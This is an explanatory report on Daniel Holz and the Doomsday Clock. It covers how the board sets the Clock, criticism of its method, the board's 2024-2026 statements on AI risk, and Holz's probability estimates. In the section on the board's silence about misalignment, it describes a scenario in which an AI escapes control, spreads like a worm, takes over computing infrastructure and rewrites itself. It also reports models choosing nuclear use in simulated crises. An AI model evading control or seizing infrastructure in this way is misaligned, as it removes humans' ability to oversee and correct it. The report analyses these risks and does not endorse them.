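# Daniel Holz on AI, the Doomsday Clock and teaching existential risk

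## Daniel Holz and how the Doomsday Clock is set

Daniel Holz is an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago who chairs the Science and Security Board, the group of experts that sets the Doomsday Clock. The Clock symbolizes how close humanity is to a human-made catastrophe, represented by midnight. It belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit founded in 1945 by scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb. On January 27, 2026, the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board's reasons included nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence.

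Holz talks about these dangers both as a board member and as an individual. The board publishes an agreed text every January, and speaking to the press about it is part of a member's job, according to the Bulletin's page on the *Science and Security Board*. Holz also has personal views on the odds, and in February 2026 told Liron Shapira, host of the interview show Doom Debates, that the Clock's assessment is distinct from "my own personal way of thinking about it."

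### From gravitational waves to the board

Holz studied physics at Princeton and earned a doctorate at Chicago. He applies general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to astrophysics and cosmology, and much of his work is about black holes. He belongs to the collaboration behind LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, which looks for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time from events such as the collision of two black holes. He was part of the team that announced the first detection in early 2016, and of the team that first observed a pair of neutron stars through both gravitational waves and light in 2017. He received an award for undergraduate teaching in 2015 and a Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics in 2016.

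Holz joined the board in March 2017, as the Bulletin announced in *Meet our new board members* (2017). By December 2022 Holz was co-chair with Sharon Squassoni (Spinazze, 2022), and by July 2024 Starkey (2024) called Holz chair. UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, which the university last reviewed in October 2026, still names Holz as chair. Holz has therefore led or co-led the board for every setting since 2023.

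### Why nuclear scientists made a clock

The Bulletin grew out of a failed attempt to stop the atomic bombing of Japan. In June 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, the Nobel laureate James Franck and several colleagues sent the US secretary of war the Franck Report, which urged a public demonstration of the bomb in an uninhabited area before any use against Japan. When the report had no effect, nearly 70 Manhattan Project employees signed a second petition, which also failed. By September, according to UChicago News, the scientists had formed the Bulletin to tell the public what they had built and what it might lead to.

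Holz explained why he finds this history instructive in a December 2024 interview with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier for the Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Holz and Patja (2024), in *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock*). In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and it had very few. The founders nonetheless expected other countries to build their own, hydrogen bombs to follow, and arsenals to grow. As Holz reads the early documents, all their worries came true except the last, a third world war that annihilates humanity. He thinks climate scientists and AI researchers who are alarmed today are in the same position. The parallel is suggestive, but it rests on a single group of worried inventors. They were right about how the technology would develop, but it is still an open question whether it will lead to the war they feared.

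The Clock first appeared in 1947, when the Bulletin turned from a newsletter into a magazine and needed a cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock face at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye," according to the Bulletin's history, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Every later setting is a move relative to that starting point, which was chosen for how it looked on the page. Until his death in 1973, the editor Eugene Rabinowitch decided when to move the hands, after talking with scientists and policy experts around the world. The board now makes that decision.

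These are the settings that matter most for what follows:

| Year | Time to midnight | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First cover |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | US and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War; START arms treaty |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and inaction on climate |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate danger, made worse by information warfare |
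| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | No move |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and failing cooperation |

The meaning of midnight has changed. It first stood for a nuclear exchange. In 2007 the Bulletin added catastrophic climate change, which fits the metaphor less well. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, conceded that climate has no clear before and after, though it does have tipping points from which there may be no return. Holz takes midnight to mean the end of civilization. He told Shapira that some people may still be alive, but without electricity, cell phones or functioning governments. This is less severe than human extinction, though the word "doomsday" can suggest otherwise.

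### How the board arrives at a number

The board's 18 members have backgrounds ranging from diplomacy and military history to nuclear science, and some now have close ties to AI. In June 2026 the Bulletin announced two appointments in *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (2026). Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist, also serves on the Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic. Lin, who previously served on the board from 2016 to 2025, studies cyber conflict and AI, including how AI might affect nuclear escalation.

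Holz has described the yearly routine in both interviews. Members split into groups by subject and write white papers on the issues they see. Then everyone meets, and each group presents what happened over the past year, what worries it and what it is tracking. The subjects are nuclear weapons, climate, biology and what the board calls disruptive technologies, which include AI, space warfare and hypersonic weapons. Members also spend a lot of time on misinformation and disinformation. Holz told Shapira that in recent years the biologists have reliably given the most frightening presentation. The latest example was mirror life, synthetic organisms with molecules of the opposite handedness to all known life, which might spread unchecked because nothing has evolved to eat them.

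After the presentations, the board asks whether things got better or worse over the past year and how the present compares with the rest of the Clock's history. The hands have to reflect both answers. The members meet at least twice a year, consult the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates, and aim for consensus. Holz told Frazier and colleagues that people get tense and passionate because they are discussing their own lives as much as anyone's.

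The board doesn't use a formula to convert the white papers into seconds. "There's no math involved," Holz told Shapira, adding that he would like to develop a "doomsday equation." The board can publish only one number, not a range, which leaves little room for nuance. Holz says the message therefore has to be pretty clear.

The setting of eighty-five seconds to midnight is a judgment about how dangerous the present is, based on the past year and on earlier decades. Holz is firm that the number is "not predictive" and does not forecast when a catastrophe will come, or even that one will. He also thinks that complacency is part of the danger. During the Cold War people knew the situation was bad and were careful; at the same level of danger, a public that sees no problem is more likely to stumble into a war through miscalculation. On that view, a warning can work by helping to prevent what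 it warns about, which makes it hard to score the Clock the way one would score a forecaster.

### Does the setting measure anything?

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, took up this point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), calling the Clock a stunt that tracks no objective indicator of nuclear security. He correctly noted that the hands were farther from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007 (seven minutes versus five). Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* reports that the minute hand did not move during the crisis. According to Discover's *The Doomsday Clock in Fiction and Reality*, the next move was away from midnight, after the treaty that ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

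The usual defense is that the Clock reflects slow-changing conditions, such as arsenals, treaties and whether rivals are talking, rather than day-to-day threats. By that standard, the world was in better shape in 1963, with a new treaty, than in 1961. This seems a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency. But if the Clock doesn't reflect crises, "the closest it has ever been" means only that the setting is the lowest on record, not that January 2026 was more dangerous than the worst days of October 1962.

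Holz has not always kept to the narrower claim. In the Lawfare interview, Holz said that nuclear risk was arguably greater than ever, or at least comparable with the missile crisis. With Shapira, Holz called the present the "most dangerous moment ever in the history of the clock." Yet in the same conversation Holz recalled that people involved in the Cold War's close calls compared the outcome to a coin toss, and that Kennedy had said as much about Cuba. If a couple of weeks in 1962 carried odds anything like that, it is hard to see how 2026 could be worse without counting dangers that did not exist then. The board does count them, which means the clock's scale in 2026 differs from its scale in 1962.

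Pinker's complaint about objective indicators still holds. The board considers many measurable things, from warhead counts to global temperature, but its procedure has no rule for how much any of them should move the hands.

### What is a second worth?

The clock moved from 90 to 89 seconds to midnight in 2025, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell the difference. Alex Barasch, writing in Slate, faulted the Bulletin for neither explaining its method nor trying to quantify it. Shapira agrees with Holz that the danger is enormous, but would like the board to work out a probability first and then publish a table that translates it into clock time, an idea Holz loved.

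In *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the Bulletin explains the one-second move by saying that the world was already so close to catastrophe that even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger. That makes sense if the second is meant to show direction. The board concluded that things had got worse and moved the hands by the smallest step that would show it. The board also has to move in small steps because so little time is left on the clock. The 1991 setting was twelve times as far from midnight as the 2026 one, and if the board still moved in whole minutes, it could move the hands closer to midnight only once more.

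But nobody outside the board can check what the size of a move means. The hands moved four seconds in 2026 and one in 2025, and there is no way to establish that 2026 was four times as bad, or even that the board meant to suggest it was. Holz in effect concedes this when he wishes for an equation. Until something like one exists, the direction of a move is worth taking seriously as the consensus of informed people, but not the exact number of seconds.

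### One number for unlike dangers

Nuclear war could be over in an hour, while climate change unfolds over decades and the risks from AI are uncertain in both timing and form. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has objected that mixing such different threats can paralyze people, who often make more progress on smaller, more specific problems, such as preventing the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon.

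Holz defends the single number on the grounds that the dangers share a remedy. He told Shapira that dealing with any of them takes international cooperation, which countries are now tearing apart. Alongside the number, the board's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) comes with separate material on each area and a list of specific steps, including renewed US–Russian talks on nuclear arsenals and international measures to prevent the creation of mirror life. This answers much of Sandberg's objection, at least for people who read more than the headline.

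Two opposite developments, such as a good arms treaty and an alarming advance in AI, could cancel out and leave the Doomsday Clock's hands where they were. Someone who hears only "85 seconds" cannot tell whether AI accounts for most of the danger or hardly any of it.

### Alarm, and what it is for

Barasch also argued that permanent high alert helps neither policy nor science. Frazier raised a similar worry with Holz, asking whether the Clock is meant to provoke "a little bit of healthy panic" and whether moving it back might make people complacent. Holz answered by describing the founders' wish in 1945 to inform and warn the public and policymakers, without taking up the word "panic". A few minutes later, though, Holz said that nobody who really studies these risks thinks it will all be fine and that "everyone is terrified."

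The Bulletin officially describes the Clock in gentler terms. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that the Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, calls the Clock both a metaphor for the danger and a call to action. Its members have long insisted that they want to spur people to act, not frighten them. Holz wants people to talk about the subject at all. "We need these discussions," he told Shapira. The Clock does reach a large audience, and according to Lin, millions of people hear the announcement every year.

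The best reply to the charge of despair is that the Clock's hands have sometimes moved away from midnight. The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* counted 24 moves by the time of its interview with Bronson, eight of them away from midnight. Most of those eight followed government actions, such as the test ban of 1963, the first strategic arms limits of 1972, the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, and START in 1991. They show what kind of event the Bulletin would count as progress.

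The Clock last moved back in 2010, after climate talks in Copenhagen and the opening of new US–Russian arms negotiations. The three moves since the Walrus count have all been toward midnight, and the Clock has never moved back during Holz's time on the board. "Some years, the clock goes back," Holz told Shapira, which is true of the Clock's history but not of the past decade and a half. None of the eight backward moves had anything to do with AI, so there is no precedent for how good news about AI would affect the Clock.

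One of Holz's observations bears on whether the yearly warning changes what people do. The January 2026 statement prominently noted that New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, would soon expire. The treaty lapsed on February 5, nine days after the announcement made headlines around the world. "Most people didn't even notice," Holz told Shapira the following week.

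## What the Clock statements of 2024 to 2026 say about AI

Each January the board publishes a short main statement and a longer section on each subject it tracks. It covers AI under disruptive technologies. The board did not attribute the Clock's setting to AI alone in any of these three years. In January 2024 it called generative AI the past year's most significant development in disruptive technology, but left the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight.

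### From a contested idea to a listed danger

The board directly addressed whether AI could itself be an existential risk only in 2024. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), it reported that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 had led some respected experts to fear existential risk from further rapid progress. It called the point "highly contested" and noted the opposing argument that such risk is speculative and distracts from the harm AI does today. The board also argued that AI can do physical harm only through a link to a device that changes the physical world. It said that if someone connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, the existential threat to humanity "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI."

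This is a claim about where to put the blame. If removing the AI system would have prevented the war, it hardly matters for prevention that warheads did the killing. The argument also assumes that people install the link on purpose. A system could get connected without such a decision if it could talk an employee into making the connection or break into the machine at the other end. The board partly recognized the problem, citing an autonomous laboratory in which robots made new materials using the output of language models. It warned that "bad human decisions" to put AI in control of important physical systems could threaten humanity, but it treated the mistake as always a human one.

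Two years later Holz described a similar case to Shapira, in which an AI system in nuclear command hallucinates something and civilization ends. He left open whether nuclear weapons or AI would be the cause. The board's answer in 2024 had been the weapons.

The main statement of 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), covers particular uses of AI, in biology, in weapons and in spreading falsehoods, but not the debate about existential risk from AI. The board's separate technology section that year raised much the same concerns, and Common Dreams (2025) quoted its warning that AI has "great potential" to speed up the corruption of information.

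In 2026 AI moved up to the first paragraph of the main statement from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" with nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and "other apocalyptic dangers." The board argued that reducing all of them takes international cooperation, which great-power competition is undermining. Read literally, the list includes AI among the apocalyptic dangers, which goes further than the board did in 2024. However, AI is the only item the board qualified with "potential", and the board never explained what, if anything, had changed its mind.

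The board's view of governments changed visibly between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 it was encouraged that the European Union had proposed rules, President Biden had issued an executive order, 28 countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI, and 51 states had backed a declaration on responsible military use. By 2026 the Trump administration had revoked a previous executive order on AI safety. The EU's AI Act had come into force, but the US government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken it. The darker tone of 2026 therefore owes much more to the board's sense that the major powers had stopped trying to restrain the newest AI systems than to anything it wrote about what those systems could do.

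### Four routes to catastrophe

Across the three years, the board described four main ways AI adds to the danger, none of which requires an AI system with its own aims.

The most direct danger from AI is in nuclear command. Armed forces also use AI for logistics and planning, which the board considers relatively benign. The risk is greater when a system helps people decide whether to use weapons. In a crisis, such a system might sift warning data and intelligence and give an assessment to a commander who has very little time and cannot see how the system reached its conclusion. Even if a human still gives the order, a wrong assessment could be the reason they give it.

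That is why a promise to keep a human in charge does not satisfy the board. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board noted that the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, had said a human would always make the final decision but thought it conceivable that AI would be part of the systems that support it. The board replied that even then, heavy dependence on "black-box systems" could be a serious danger. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds a technical reason for concern, which is that peacetime data differ from data in a crisis. A system could perform well for years in peacetime and still be unreliable in a crisis, and there have been few nuclear crises to test it on.

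Herbert Lin, not Holz, spoke for the board on this subject at the 2025 announcement. *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), the Bulletin's press release, quotes Lin asking how and when, "if at all," AI should support decisions about nuclear use, assuming that a human always makes the final decision.

In 2026 the board proposed that the United States, Russia and China hold talks on guidelines for AI in their militaries, particularly in nuclear command and control. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had already agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Chatham House suggests extending that agreement to every nuclear-armed state, or having states make separate declarations if a joint one proves too hard. Such commitments would be worth having, but they would miss much of what worries the board, because an AI system that only gives advice could comply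 with a ban on AI launch decisions and still mislead the person who makes them.

The second route is lethal autonomous weapons, which find and destroy targets without human intervention. In 2024 the board noted American plans to deploy thousands of autonomous, nonnuclear systems within two years. In 2025 it reported that armed forces had used AI for targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East, and it asked how far states would let machines make decisions that could kill on a vast scale. Lin also raised autonomous weapons at that year's announcement.

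The board did not spell out how such weapons would end civilization. Presumably they would turn a clash between nuclear powers into a larger war before anyone could stop it. By 2026 its technology section had only a passing reference to "autonomous systems." In 2024 the board sketched a two-stage remedy of agreeing first on the areas, such as military and biotechnology applications, in which common rules should govern AI, and then on the rules themselves and how to carry them out. The military guidelines it called for in 2026 would presumably cover these weapons, though it did not name them.

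The third route is the design of pathogens. The board credits AI with some important discoveries, including much more accurate predictions of the structures and interactions of proteins and other biological molecules. This knowledge could also help someone design a disease. In 2025 the board warned that terrorists or countries might become able to design biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. It repeated the warning about AI-aided pathogens in 2026, though that year's technology section was more guarded and attributed the concern to "some researchers." An attacker would still have to make the organism and release it, and the board did not discuss how much AI helps with either step.

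It did discuss what would happen afterward. The board thought the rapid decline of American public health infrastructure and expertise was perhaps the most immediate biological concern, because it weakens the response to any outbreak, designed or natural. The board also asked countries to cooperate on "meaningful measures" against AI-made biological threats, through international agreements and national regulation. That request is vague, especially compared with the one about mirror life in the same sentence, which is that nobody create it.

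Disinformation, the last of the four, works indirectly. Language models and deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos) make false material easier to spread and harder to detect. People then lose the shared facts they need to argue about policy, and governments find it harder to deal with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. In 2025 the board called the spread of misinformation, disinformation and conspiracy theories a "potent threat multiplier" for everything else on its list. It has also become more certain about AI's part. In 2024 it wrote that AI-enabled corruption of information "may be" an important factor in preventing an effective response to the other threats, and in 2026 that such corruption "will likely remain an important obstacle."

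One of the board's 2026 examples was President Trump sharing AI-generated videos about the "medbed," a supposed medical technology from a conspiracy theory. The example shows that AI-generated misinformation exists, but the board did not estimate how much AI has worsened the problem. Arms control and climate policy were both in trouble long before deepfakes.

The board's remedy for disinformation is its least developed. In its technology section, the board calls for "appropriate governance" of AI and social media platforms, while noting that many platforms are pulling back from moderating content. Two of the four actions listed in its main 2026 statement concern AI, one in biology and one in the military. None of the four concerns disinformation, although the board considers it an obstacle to solving all the other problems.

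### How Holz presented it

As chair, Holz has continued to present AI as one of several threats. Announcing the move to 89 seconds in January 2025, he said that advances in biotechnology, AI and space had "far outpaced policy, regulation and a thorough understanding of their consequences," as Hutchinson (2025) reported in *2025 'Doomsday Clock'*. He listed these advances after nuclear risk and climate change, then said that disinformation made all of these threats worse. He also described the factors behind the decision as "not new," according to Waite (2025) in *Good news*. The hands moved because a year had passed without enough progress, including on AI.

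The emphasis in January 2026 was on politics. Briefly's *The Doomsday Clock Is Now 85 Seconds to Midnight* quotes a statement in which Holz listed nuclear risk, climate change, disruptive technologies like AI, and biosecurity, and added "another frightening development," the rise of nationalistic autocracies. He argued that a world splitting into "us versus them" leaves everyone more vulnerable. The Irish Times' *Doomsday Clock moves closer than ever to midnight* (2026) still gave AI prominence, putting the scientists' concern about AI in military systems directly under the headline, though AI came last in the article's list of causes.

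### The missing word

All four routes involve people misusing AI or trusting it too much. About two weeks after the 2026 announcement, Shapira told Holz that the Bulletin had never explicitly acknowledged misalignment, a different danger in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend.

Shapira described a scenario in which a company or a lone researcher builds a system that no longer needs human input and is very good at carrying out plans. It spreads like a computer virus and takes over computing infrastructure, and its maker has neglected to build an off switch. The precedent is the Morris worm of the 1980s, a program that spread across the early internet because of a bug, after its author had lost the ability to call it back. A more capable system could also rewrite itself, and nobody knows how to ensure that its successors would keep its original aims. Holz agreed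 "completely" that this is a concern, and said it was hard to argue that it wouldn't happen during an AI arms race. He was "more fuzzy" on what would follow and would not say that everyone is then doomed.

Shapira also brought up a remark that Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, made in February 2024, weeks after that year's statement. Bronson had said that warnings from AI developers sounded very familiar to an organization founded by worried nuclear scientists, and that the Bulletin should listen. But "we're not yet convinced that it's existential," she said, as opposed to a tool that individuals still control. Shapira objected to the form of the remark as much as its content, arguing that belief comes in degrees and that someone can be far from convinced of a catastrophe while giving it odds that ought to alarm everyone. Holz, who personally puts the chance of losing control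 of a superintelligent AI by 2050 at 10 or 20 percent, called this fair. He said the board finds nuclear risk easier to estimate because it has a history to go on, while AI is surrounded by a "cloud of uncertainty."

Holz had three replies about the missing word. The first was that the board does discuss misalignment, and that this is one reason it lists AI as a growing concern. Holz said the alignment problem and questions such as whether there is a kill switch underlie the calls for regulation and guardrails, or "at least that's what I have in mind when I read this document."

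This account doesn't describe the document well, though there is no reason to doubt it as a description of the meetings. Neither the main statement of 2026 nor the technology section mentions misalignment, superintelligence, a kill switch or people losing control of an AI system. The board did deplore the end of the American executive order and the pressure on the EU's law, so the call for guardrails is real. But its two specific proposals on AI cover biological threats and military use, and neither rules out a company training a system it has no way of controlling.

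The board also wrote that the growing sophistication of language models, together with doubts about their accuracy and tendency to "hallucinate," had generated public debate about the risks of AI. Hallucinations are errors, but a misaligned system might make no errors and still be dangerous, because it is competent at something nobody wanted. In 2024 the board had reported that respected experts feared existential risk from further progress. The 2026 text is less explicit about this, even though it ranks AI higher.

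Holz's second reply was that a single number allows little nuance. That is true of the 85 seconds, but the board also published pages of text with it, including a full paragraph on mirror life, which nobody has yet created. One defense of the board is that mirror life was an obvious topic to include, because scientists from nine countries had recently issued a joint warning with a clear request, and there was nothing as clear-cut for AI. Even so, one sentence on loss of control would have answered Shapira.

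In his third reply, Holz guessed that the board will probably become more specific about AI "as the years go on," and he promised to read the statement again. The next statement is due in January 2027, and two articles hint at a change in emphasis, though neither commits the board to anything. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), a Bulletin article co-written by John Mecklin, who edits the Clock statements, covered a gathering of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican in July 2026. The participants warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was eroding human control over existential decisions. In September, *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), relayed an American interview in which Holz called AI an "extremely urgent threat" and compared it with the Manhattan Project.

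At least one member has gone much further in public. Jon Wolfsthal endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation," and added that governments must recognize the risks and act together. When Shapira asked Holz whether he basically agreed, Holz said yes, and that the endorsement was consistent with the board's statement that governments need to take action. Wolfsthal's call for government action does match that statement, but the board has published nothing like his claim about annihilation, and Holz's own odds are far below "almost certainly."

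### The case for putting nuclear decisions first

Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic have made a respectable argument that the board's emphasis is right anyway. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) begins with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon says that staff at the companies trying to build a self-improving superintelligence sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Slovic and Lin observe that statements like this make people afraid of an AI that escapes human control and starts a nuclear war by itself. They answer that superintelligence, by any definition, does not exist yet, but existing AI systems could bring about a nuclear war with humans still nominally in charge.

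They point to three ways this could happen. AI can amplify the blind spots in human judgment, speed up a spiral of escalation, and overwhelm leaders with information when they most need to think. All three concern the person who receives the AI's output. This extends the board's worry about black boxes, since even accurate information could do harm if it arrived too fast for anyone to weigh it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) also argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. The commentary discusses a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. This result is a good reason never to let a language model make that decision, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a real crisis, where a human would currently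 make the choice with a model's advice.

This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. People who dismiss rogue AI as science fiction and people who expect it within two years can both support strict limits on AI in nuclear command. The limits might also help a little against a misaligned system, by removing one of the links to the physical world that the board wrote about in 2024. They would not help against a system that found another way to cause harm, which is the case Shapira cares about most.

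Slovic and Lin's argument gives the board good reason to put nuclear decisions first. But the board already lists dangers as different as sea-level rise and anti-satellite weapons, so the argument hardly justifies leaving out misalignment.

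## Holz's own risk estimates and how the dangers combine

The Doomsday Clock gives a time rather than a probability. Holz gave Shapira his own probability estimates in February 2026, after a string of caveats. The board has published no similar figures.

### Two estimates

Shapira asked for Holz's P(doom), his estimated probability of catastrophe. Many people use the term for AI alone, but Holz counted every cause. Like the Clock, he took doom to mean the end of civilization, and his estimate covered a century or perhaps longer. He said he had a distribution in mind rather than a single number, "probably peaked in the thirty or forty, maybe up to fifty percent." He would be shocked if the true value were below 20 percent, but he didn't think it was 99 percent either, because he has hope. In a podcast episode the year before, *Existential Risk* (2025), he had said that "doom is not inevitable."

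His estimate for AI covers a narrower risk. Shapira first asked for the probability of doom from an autonomous AI that nobody can control, but Holz gave no number. Shapira then put his own chance of losing control of a superintelligent, unaligned AI by 2050 at about 50 percent, and asked Holz for his estimate between 1 and 50 percent. Holz said he would probably end up at 10 or 20 percent, with big uncertainties, and that the figure might need to be much higher. He added that much was still unknown about what exactly would go wrong.

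About 15 minutes later, Shapira restated this as a chance of ten to twenty percent or more of "extincting everybody." Holz did not object and went on to defend the Clock statement. But he had agreed only to a figure for losing control, and had declined to say that everyone would then be doomed, so the extinction estimate is Shapira's.

The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. If a 10 percent risk over 24 years continued at the same yearly rate, it would reach about 36 percent over a century, and a 20 percent risk would reach about 60 percent. AI alone would then match or exceed Holz's estimate for all causes, even before counting nuclear war. Both estimates could hold if the danger from AI is concentrated in the next few decades, or if civilization often survives a loss of control. Holz is vague about what happens after a loss of control, which suggests the second explanation, but he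 hasn't stated it explicitly.

Some people who work on AI are more worried than Holz. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. His number is similar to Holz's but is for a much worse outcome in less than half the time. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that, the same week, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." But *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026) reports that some computer scientists at Holz's own university and at Northwestern think fears of an imminent threat are largely exaggerated.

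Hubinger's figure provoked an objection that also applies to Holz. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that people who hear a percentage from someone with an impressive title assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Holz accepts the point about data. He told Shapira that humanity has had "one run at it," so nobody can compute a frequency from past cases. He instead uses a Bayesian method, in which he starts from a stated prior belief, adjusts it as evidence comes in, and defends each step.

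That seems a reasonable way to express a belief, and a wide range is more honest than a single number. But Holz hasn't yet published how he reached his estimate. The boldest part is the minimum of 20 percent, since he sees "no possible argument" for anything lower, and many people would argue for a lower figure. He said he could explain the minimum, and his reading of the Cold War was the closest he came to doing so.

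### Which danger gets the blame

Shapira also asked for the three most likely causes if humanity does die out. Holz wouldn't rank them. He said nuclear war is the easiest to picture, because a handful of individuals can each order a launch without checks and balances, and everything could be over within the hour. But something has to lead up to the launch. If an error by an AI system in nuclear command causes it, the cause of extinction could count as either AI or nuclear war.

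In his other, slower example, climate change drives tens or hundreds of millions of people from their homes. Countries fight over clean water and farmland because land that used to grow crops no longer does, and one of those wars turns nuclear. Most people would attribute the deaths to nuclear weapons, although the war might never have happened in a stable climate.

Shapira wanted to count each cause separately. He put the chance of climate change directly killing half of humanity by 2050 at about 1 percent, and the chance of nuclear war doing so at about 20 percent. Holz accepted that the two risks differ in direct deaths over the coming decades, but he objected to counting them separately. He prefers to compare a world with climate change to one without it and ask how much more likely doom is in the first, where, he said, "all these other risks go up significantly."

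This is a better question than "what killed us?" for anyone deciding what to fix, because it is about the difference a fix would make. Oddly, the shares no longer add up to 100 percent. If a war required both a drought and a faulty AI system, removing either would have prevented it, so each gets full credit.

Holz also told Shapira that the board treats the dangers equally because they are "all equally a concern." The two-worlds comparison shows that a danger with a small direct toll can still matter a great deal, but not that all the dangers matter equally. How much such a danger matters depends on numbers that nobody has.

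### The unfinished equation

Holz hopes to pin down those numbers with his "doomsday equation." It would have a term for each hazard, a prior for each term, and interaction terms for how one hazard affects another. He has started on it and calls it "a sobering exercise." Each hazard taken alone gives a reasonable-sounding number, but with even "very mild couplings, things change radically."

Holz has not published the equation, but a toy version with numbers invented for this report shows what he means. Suppose there are four hazards, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of ending civilization when the others are absent. Together they come to 0.4 percent a year. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.996 to the 100th power, or about 67 percent, which leaves a 33 percent chance that civilization ends.

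If each hazard raises the yearly rate of each of the others by 20 percent, the three others together raise a hazard's rate by 60 percent, to 0.16 percent a year. The last column below shows the two-worlds comparison with one of the four hazards removed.

| Effect of each hazard on each of the others | Combined risk per year | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 100 years with one hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
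| None | 0.4% | 33% | 26% |
| Raises its rate by 20% | 0.64% | 47% | 34% |
| Raises its rate by 50% | 1% | 63% | 45% |

Holz's "radically" is fair for the bottom row, where the total nearly doubles, but a bit strong for the middle one. The last column shows that getting rid of one hazard lowers the total by 7 percentage points without interactions and by 18 with strong ones. A hazard that can't end civilization by itself can still add to the risk by making others more likely. If there are three hazards of 0.1 percent a year and a fourth raises each of their rates by half, the risk over a century goes from 26 to 36 percent. Holz gives climate change roughly this role.

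But an estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war based on the actual world already includes some of the strain from climate change and AI, so adding an interaction term would count that strain twice. The jumps in the table appear only because the 0.1 percent figures describe each hazard in a world without the other three, a situation nobody has ever observed.

Connections between dangers can also lower the total risk. Suppose three hazards each have a 10 percent chance of striking in a given period. If they are independent, the chance that at least one strikes is 27 percent. If they always strike together, it is only 10 percent, because the disasters all happen in the same 10 percent of possible futures. Holz's statement that "everything is interconnected" is therefore not enough to show that the total is higher. The total goes up only when one danger makes another more likely than it would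 otherwise have been.

The connection between the hazards that Holz stresses most is the breakdown of international cooperation. If that breakdown is making every hazard worse and the separate estimates don't yet reflect it, the total estimate should rise. If they already reflect it, the hazards' shared cause is a reason to lower the total.

The case that AI feeds other dangers is fairly good. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reports that scientists have shown AI can be used to produce novel viruses, and wants layered defenses before the capability matures. Slovic and Lin describe how AI could push leaders toward nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, have presented a joint report on converging risks, and the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, calls AI "a force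 multiplier" across nuclear, biological, cyber and military systems. Holz has said that AI is "supercharging" disinformation, which makes all the other threats harder to deal with.

These are all reasons to think that some interaction terms are positive, but they don't show how large the terms are, and a few could be negative. For instance, Holz calls recent advances in biology extraordinarily beneficial, and better drugs would make a pandemic less deadly whether or not AI helped to cause it. An equation with made-up interaction terms would produce a number no more reliable than the board's discussion, but other people could see the terms and argue about them.

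### Is AI in a class of its own?

Shapira thinks AI is "in a league of its own." He argues that people have muddled through with nuclear weapons for decades, at a risk of perhaps 1 percent a year, and can hope to keep doing so. In biology, defenders can hope to stay ahead of the threats. But in his view, nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI, companies may be only a few years from building one, and there would be no second attempt.

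Holz replied that he basically agreed about AI but sharply disagreed about nuclear weapons. He said superintelligence might be decades away, while nuclear war could happen today. He thinks people who look soberly at the Cold War conclude that humanity was very lucky, and that a 50% chance of getting through it may be an optimistic estimate.

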